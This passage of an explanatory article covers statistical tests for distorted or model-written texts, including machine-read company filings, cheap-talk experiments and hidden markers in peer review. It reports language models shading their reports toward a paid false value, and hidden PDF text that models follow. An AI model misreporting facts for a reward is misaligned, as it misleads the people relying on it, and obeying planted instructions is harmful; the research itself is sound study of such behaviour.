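These scores require another text about the same item. A paper usually has several reviews, but many documents, such as job applications, have no second text to compare against. The guarantee also holds only if the author has no access to the reference. A student who obtains the model answer can copy it and get an excellent score, and a reviewer who reads the other reviews first can repeat their points. The operator therefore has to keep references secret until everyone has submitted.

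Authors can also coordinate. If two reviewers agree to mention the same minor lemma, their reviews will share information even if neither has read the rest of the paper. Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee does not cover such collusion. Choosing the reference review at random helps little when a paper has three reviewers, because two colluding reviewers will still be compared with each other half the time.

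Graders can coordinate without an agreement. If everyone expects the others to judge essays by their spelling, judging by spelling is the best way to match them. Lu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2016), who found a stable outcome of this kind in peer grading, in which everyone uses a low-effort shortcut. Conditioning on a synopsis, as GEM-S does, removes a shortcut only if the operator can identify it in advance.

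References written by a language model cause a similar problem. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if all reviewers submitted GPT-4o's reviews, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. An author who guessed which model wrote the references could generate a matching text in seconds. Robertson and Koyejo's results may already contain this effect, because most of the texts they compared came from GPT-4o-mini. The human reviews of ICLR papers had a lower average TVD-MI score (0.82) than the model's low-effort reviews.

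### Shared details, false additions and unshared insights

An author can also raise a review's score by packing it with accurate details from the paper that don't make it more useful. The more datasets, equations and section titles the review mentions, the more likely it is to overlap with another review. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the details come from the paper itself. Robertson and Koyejo did not test reviews that were deliberately written this way.

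In the GEM study, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues found that reviews by several large language models scored higher than human reviews, even after they removed the influence of the abstract. They suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated themselves, which human reviewers often leave out. When they also removed the influence of those points, the human reviews scored highest.

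Adding false claims to a text may lower its score very little. The statement-level method checks whether a text supports the reference's claims, but not whether the text's other claims are true. Someone could therefore write an accurate review, add an invented flaw and keep most of the score. In Robertson and Koyejo's test on news articles, summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy had a TVD-MI score of 0.62, compared with 0.70 for faithful summaries and 0.64 for human-written ones. Summaries that changed the facts instead of adding to them scored 0.37.

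The opposite problem affects an author who is right when everyone else is wrong. Lu and colleagues mention the well-known question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, so the correct answer, no, matches fewer of the other answers. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a fatal error that nobody else noticed gets no credit for it from these scores. Adding references makes it more likely that one of them mentions the error, but it doesn't help if only one reviewer found it.

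## Testing a body of reports for distortion

A regulator with thousands of company reports, or a conference with thousands of reviews, may want to know whether authors have changed their writing to influence a reader. A statistical test starts by assuming that they haven't, which is called the null hypothesis, and measures how surprising the texts would be under that assumption. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the texts would be very surprising.

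A rejection can have causes other than distortion. If companies use 10% fewer negative words than last year, they may be hiding bad news, or they may have had a better year. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can compare authors with different incentives, set the incentive themselves in an experiment, or plant something in the authors' source material.

### Company filings and machine readers

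Listed companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investment firms run programs that download and analyse them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested whether companies write differently when more of these programs download their reports, in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020), which *The Review of Financial Studies* published in 2023.

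The researchers counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day. Machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Five of the ten investment firms that downloaded the most were hedge funds that trade with computer models. The researchers measured a company's machine readership as the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads its filings had received over the previous four quarters. Because this measure covers only earlier filings, the wording of a new filing can't affect it.

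Companies with many machine readers also tend to differ in other ways, such as being larger and having more heavily traded shares. The researchers therefore looked for an event that changed what the machines measured. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Analysts had long used a general dictionary from Harvard, but almost three quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. The new list became a leading tool for programs that measure the tone of financial texts.

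The null hypothesis is that, after 2011, companies with many machine readers changed their use of the listed words by the same amount as other companies. The comparison is called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented figures, in listed words per 100:

| Companies | Before 2011 | After 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many machine readers | 1.70 | 1.45 | −0.25 |
| Few machine readers | 1.60 | 1.50 | −0.10 |

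Both groups used fewer negative words, perhaps because the economy had recovered. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected both groups equally and leaves −0.15.

Cao and colleagues estimated this difference with a regression:

negative words = β₁ (machine downloads × after 2011) + β₂ (machine downloads) + other terms.

The other terms control for the year, the company or its industry, downloads by people, and characteristics such as size and profitability. Under the null hypothesis, β₁ is zero. In a sample of 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016, excluding 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an extra fall of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points after 2011, or about one fewer negative word per 1,000. The average filing had 16 per 1,000. The effect is small (0.15 standard deviations) but statistically significant at the 1% level.

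Several further results fit the idea that companies were writing for machines:

- The use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in the same way. In one version of the analysis it rose, as it would if companies replaced newly listed words with synonyms.
- Until 2011, the gap between the two word counts moved in parallel for the third of filings with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest. It then diverged.
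- Companies about to raise money, which gain more from a good impression, cut the listed words more. Those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where misleading wording is more dangerous, cut them less.
- Companies with many machine readers also cut words from Loughran and McDonald's other lists, which cover lawsuits, uncertainty, and weak or strong commitment.

There is also some direct evidence of motive. Luke Ellis, the head of the hedge fund Man Group, took coaching to avoid saying words in public that algorithms might pick up.

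### Other explanations for the filings

Another possible explanation is that companies with many machine readers had less bad news to report after the financial crisis. "Restructuring", "termination" and "restatement" were among the words whose use fell most, and a company that hasn't restated its accounts has no need to write "restatement". Cao and colleagues added restructurings, restatements and forced changes of chief executive to the regression, and the result held. This makes the explanation less likely, but these controls don't cover every kind of bad news.

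The 2011 date is also imprecise, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been publicly available since 2009 and some companies could have reacted earlier. Cao and colleagues point out that the paper had only 10 citations before 2011 and 243 by 2013, which suggests that few people knew the list at first.

A third possibility is that companies were writing for people who had learned about the list. The regression controls for how many times people downloaded a filing, but not for how they read it. An analyst at a hedge fund may read a filing that the fund's program has also scored, and the company may care about both the analyst's opinion and the program's score.

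The researchers repeated the test with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that can classify whole sentences. Because the download records ended in 2017, the researchers instead measured machine readership by the share of a company's stock held by investors who had advertised jobs in AI. A second measure used the supply of IT graduates in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters. Investors usually chose their headquarters long before AI mattered, so a company's writing is unlikely to have influenced this measure.

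The null hypothesis was again that both kinds of company changed by the same amount. After 2018, the share of negative sentences in the section where managers discuss results fell significantly more at companies with more AI-equipped investors. But the data cover only one year after the release, and the researchers measured tone with a financial version of BERT from 2020, which companies could not have used to test earlier filings. The companies may have used similar tools, or the fall may have another cause.

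A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), concludes that managers consider machine readers when they prepare disclosures. That is plausible, but the regressions measure word use and don't measure intent. They also don't show that any filing was misleading. A company can change its score without hiding anything, for example by writing "we ended the contract" instead of "termination". If enough companies do this, however, the score becomes less useful to investors. The listed words predicted share returns less well after 2011, although predictions of this kind often weaken once researchers publish them.

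### Cheap talk: how an interest should change a message

In an experiment, researchers can set both the truth and what the author wants, neither of which they fully know when they study filings. The usual starting point is Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk", which means messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the receiver can't verify.

Suppose a charity knows the true quality of its reading course, a number ω between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It sends a message to a funder, who then chooses a rating a. The funder wants the rating to equal ω, but the charity wants it to be higher by a bias b. Their payoffs are

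funder: −(a − ω)²

charity: −(a − ω − b)².

If b is 0.12 and the funder believes any number the charity reports, the charity will add 0.12 to the true number. If the funder expects this and subtracts 0.12, the charity has a reason to add more. So exact numbers can't remain believable when each side anticipates the other.

A vaguer message can inform the funder without giving the charity a reason to lie. Suppose the charity says only whether its quality is below or above 0.26, and the funder rates it at the middle of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. A charity whose quality is exactly 0.26 would like a rating of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. A charity with lower quality prefers to say "below", and one with higher quality prefers to say "above".

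In general, the message divides the scale into intervals, each 4b longer than the one before, where b is the sender's bias. The maximum number of intervals is the largest N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For b = 0.12, two intervals give 0.48 and three give 1.44, so the maximum is two. For b = 0.01, it is seven. The theory therefore predicts that messages carry less information as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. In laboratory experiments, people become less informative as interests diverge, but they often reveal more than the theory predicts.

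### Measuring information against bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the sender's role to eight language models. They collected 39,569 short messages, each written by a model that had received the true value, the bias and the payoff rule. A program turned each message into the receiver's best guess of the true value. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the guesses and the true values, scaled from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information).

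The null hypothesis is that bias has no effect on the information in a message. The researchers fitted

Y = α + γ + βb,

where Y is the information, α is a constant for each model and γ one for each version of the prompt. The estimate of β was −1.71, with a standard error of 0.23, so t = −7.50 and chance is a very unlikely explanation. An increase of 0.1 in the bias lowered the information by about 0.17.

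The table compares the theory's most informative outcome with the average for seven of the models. The researchers left out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias b | Intervals in theory | Information in theory | Information measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
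| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the models mostly reported ω + b, the true value plus their own bias, rather than being strategically vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. As with the diner who reversed every report, a receiver who knows the pattern can undo it, so the exaggeration loses no information. The measured decline must come from messages that departed from the pattern or from errors in decoding.

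If every charity added 0.12 to its results, a test of information would not detect it. To detect the exaggeration, a researcher has to know the true values and regress the reported values on them. The intercept would then be 0.12 instead of 0.

Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. However, the experiment gave them little reason to be vague, because the receiver learned from many earlier messages how to correct the exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that revealed everything had an average loss of 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 for one that used the two intervals from the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness gave them a higher payoff.

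Their study also shows that automatic measurement can go wrong. In a follow-up, they told the models how many intervals the theory allows. GPT-5.5 then gave the correct intervals in 80% of its messages at a bias of 0.01, but the planned program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and measured very little information in the messages (0.17). The corrected program measured 0.54. The researchers found the error by checking the messages directly, which is also sensible when a program scores thousands of reports.

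### Comparing reports of the same fact

A simpler experiment keeps the fact being reported the same and changes the incentive. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tested small vision-language models, which process both images and text. Each model saw a red circle above a numbered scale and had to report the circle's position to a client, who would move to whatever number the model gave. One version of the prompt promised a simulated payment for an accurate report. Another made the payment highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle.

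In the main study, Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported the true position in all 120 scenes when accuracy was rewarded. When the false position was rewarded and the prompt stated the true one in words, it reported the false position in all 120. Only the reward differed, so the reward caused the change. When the model had only the image, it gave the rewarded answer in 87 scenes.

The null hypothesis for this last comparison is that the model is equally likely to follow the payment with text and with an image. McNemar's test uses only the scenes where the two results differed. In all 33 of these scenes, the model followed the payment with text but not with the image. If the format made no difference, all 33 would differ in the same direction with a probability of 2 × 0.5³³, or about 2 in 10 billion.

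Comparing only averages would have missed this difference between text and images. In a pilot with 100 scenes, the model's reports moved by 3.0 units on average with text and 2.7 with images, which was not a significant difference. But the model gave exactly the paid answer 100 times with text and only 68 times with images. Some of its other reports with images were accurate and some overshot, so they partly cancelled out in the average. A test of company reports that compares only average tone could miss a change for the same reason.

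Both experiments can prove that an incentive changed a model's reports, because the researchers controlled the incentive and knew the truth. They don't show how often human authors, or models in ordinary use, distort real reports.

### Planting a marker

Organisers who give authors a document to work from can add a marker to it. Conferences do this to find reviews copied from a language model. They add hidden text to the PDF that reviewers receive, much as some authors hide prompts in their papers. The text contains an instruction to include a certain phrase in the review.

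Rao, Kumar and colleagues developed the statistics for this method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). The organisers choose each paper's phrase at random from a long list. The null hypothesis is that people wrote all the reviews without a model, so their text is unrelated to the random choice. The test statistic is whether a review contains the phrase chosen for its paper.

The researchers tried three kinds of phrase, choosing from 1,200 ordinary openings, 1,000 rare technical terms, and 109,989 invented citations made of a surname and a year. Citations worked best. When the instruction was in white text, an average of 98.6% of reviews written by the models tested, which date from 2024, included the citation. More than 94% of reviews containing the phrase still had it after another model paraphrased them.

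If the phrase must come at a fixed place, such as the start of the review, the false-positive rate is at most one divided by the number of phrases on the list. For the invented citations, this limit is 1 in 109,989. It holds for any style of writing, because the organisers choose the phrase at random.

A test based on style doesn't have this protection. Suppose a phrase typical of language models occurs in 1% of human reviews. Every reviewer could be using it occasionally, or one reviewer in a hundred could be using it in every review and would face a false accusation each time. People's styles also change, partly because they read more text written by models.

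### Controlling false accusations over thousands of reviews

A conference that tests thousands of reviews needs a low family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of them. With 10,000 reviews and an overall limit of 1%, the usual correction for multiple tests (the Bonferroni correction) would allow each test a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. But even with a list of 109,989 citations, the rate can't go below 1 in 109,989, so under this correction the organisers couldn't flag any review.

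Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how often phrases from the list occur across all the reviews. The organisers do this before they look up which phrase belongs to which paper. If a person's review contains one listed phrase, the probability that the organisers chose that phrase for that paper is one divided by the length of the list, |W|. Adding these probabilities gives

family-wise error rate ≤ (total number of matches) / |W|.

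If 50 of the 10,000 reviews contain one of the citations and the rest contain none, the probability of even one false accusation is at most 50 / 109,989, or 0.05%. The organisers can then flag every review that contains its own paper's citation and stay well under the 1% limit. If there are too many matches, the method excludes the reviews with the most listed phrases, or the phrases that occur in the most reviews, until few enough matches remain. The researchers report no false positives in tests on more than 10,000 reviews.

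### What ICML found

ICML used a version of this method in 2026. It had assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited language models, none of whom had strongly preferred the permissive policy. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and hid an instruction in each paper to use two randomly chosen phrases in the review. The probability of choosing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion.

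The organisers flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews at the conference) by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance (the family-wise error rate) that the test would wrongly flag even one review written under the strict policy.

Each paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated reviewer, and the conference can reject the paper if that reviewer breaks the rules. It rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the flagged reviewers. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

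A flag is strong evidence that a model processed the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review. It isn't evidence that the review was wrong or biased. The organisers explicitly made no judgement about quality or intentions, and a reviewer might have agreed with everything the model wrote.

The lack of a flag is much weaker evidence. In the organisers' own trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers could also remove the hidden text or rewrite the output, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum count.

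The method also needs a document that the organisers control. A teacher could mark an assignment sheet, and an employer a list of application questions, but a regulator has no similar way to mark the material a company uses to write its annual report.

### Comparing word frequencies

Where no marker is possible, researchers can compare the words in two sets of texts. The null hypothesis is that the frequency of a word, or a feature such as average word length, is the same in both. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of 10,000 abstracts written before language models were available and in 4% of 10,000 recent ones. The difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 0.24 points, so z = 8.3, which is too large to attribute to chance.

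The result proves that the writing changed, but to connect the change with language models, researchers need texts whose origin they know. In *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 2,831 ICLR papers from 2019 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus polish the abstracts and write new summaries of the reviews. They also used an existing collection of human-written and model-written reviews. In all three kinds of text, the models used longer words and fewer common ones such as "the", and their writing scored as harder to read on a standard formula. Their reviews were also more positive than human reviews.

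A researcher can use such data to estimate how many authors used a model. Suppose the word from the example occurs in 2% of human abstracts and 10% of those polished by a model. If it occurs in 4% of recent abstracts, the share polished by a model is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 25%. This assumes that people's own vocabulary hasn't changed and that authors use models the way the researchers did.

The same word is poor evidence about an individual author. Of 10,000 recent abstracts, 2,500 would be polished, and the word would occur in 250 of them. It would also occur in 150 of the 7,500 unpolished abstracts, so an accusation based on the word would be wrong 37.5% of the time.

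Detectors that combine many features do better, but their accuracy depends on the kind of text. Zhou and colleagues trained several and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. Their best detector averaged 98.5 across the three kinds of text. Another, trained only on summaries of reviews by people and Claude, scored 91.9 on other summaries but 66.9 on abstracts.

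Even a perfect detector of this kind would not detect dishonesty. The abstracts in this study came from real papers, and the models had only polished them. An author with weak English may use a model heavily to report results honestly, and inventing results doesn't require a model.

### From a flag to an accusation

Suppose a regulator applies a test for distortion to 10,000 reports, of which 2% are distorted. The test flags 90% of the distorted reports (its power) and 1% of the undistorted ones (its false-positive rate).

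| | Reports | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 200 | 180 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

Only 180 of the 278 flagged reports, or 65%, are distorted. The other 98 are honest, even though the test wrongly flags only 1% of honest reports, because honest reports are so much more common. If only 0.2% of reports were distorted, the test would flag 18 of them and about 100 honest ones, so 85% of the accusations would be false. TVD-MI, the score based on shared information, separates faithful texts from problematic ones far less accurately than this imaginary test, so using it as a detector would produce even more false accusations.

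If 2% of reports are distorted, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,400 for 99% of the flags to be correct. A second test can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm the flags on 162 of the 180 distorted reports and on only about one of the 98 honest ones. But if both tests react to polished wording, their errors would not be independent, and they would often flag the same honest reports.

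The flags are more useful for estimating how common distortion is. The test flags 2.78% of the reports, and the regulator can correct this for the known errors:

(2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%.

This is the true share, even though the regulator doesn't know which of the flagged authors are honest. The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the regulator believed the rate was 2% instead of 1%, the same 278 flags would give an estimate of 0.9%.

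Comparisons of companies and of word frequencies can therefore support claims about groups. Cao and colleagues have good evidence that companies with many machine readers changed their wording more than others did, but a single company that stopped using "restatement" may have had no restatement to report. Because a planted marker has a known and extremely low false-positive rate, it can support a claim about one author, but only that the author used a model.

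Showing that one author distorted a report requires comparing the report with the facts. For the charity's reading course, that means checking the test records to see who took the first test and who took the last.
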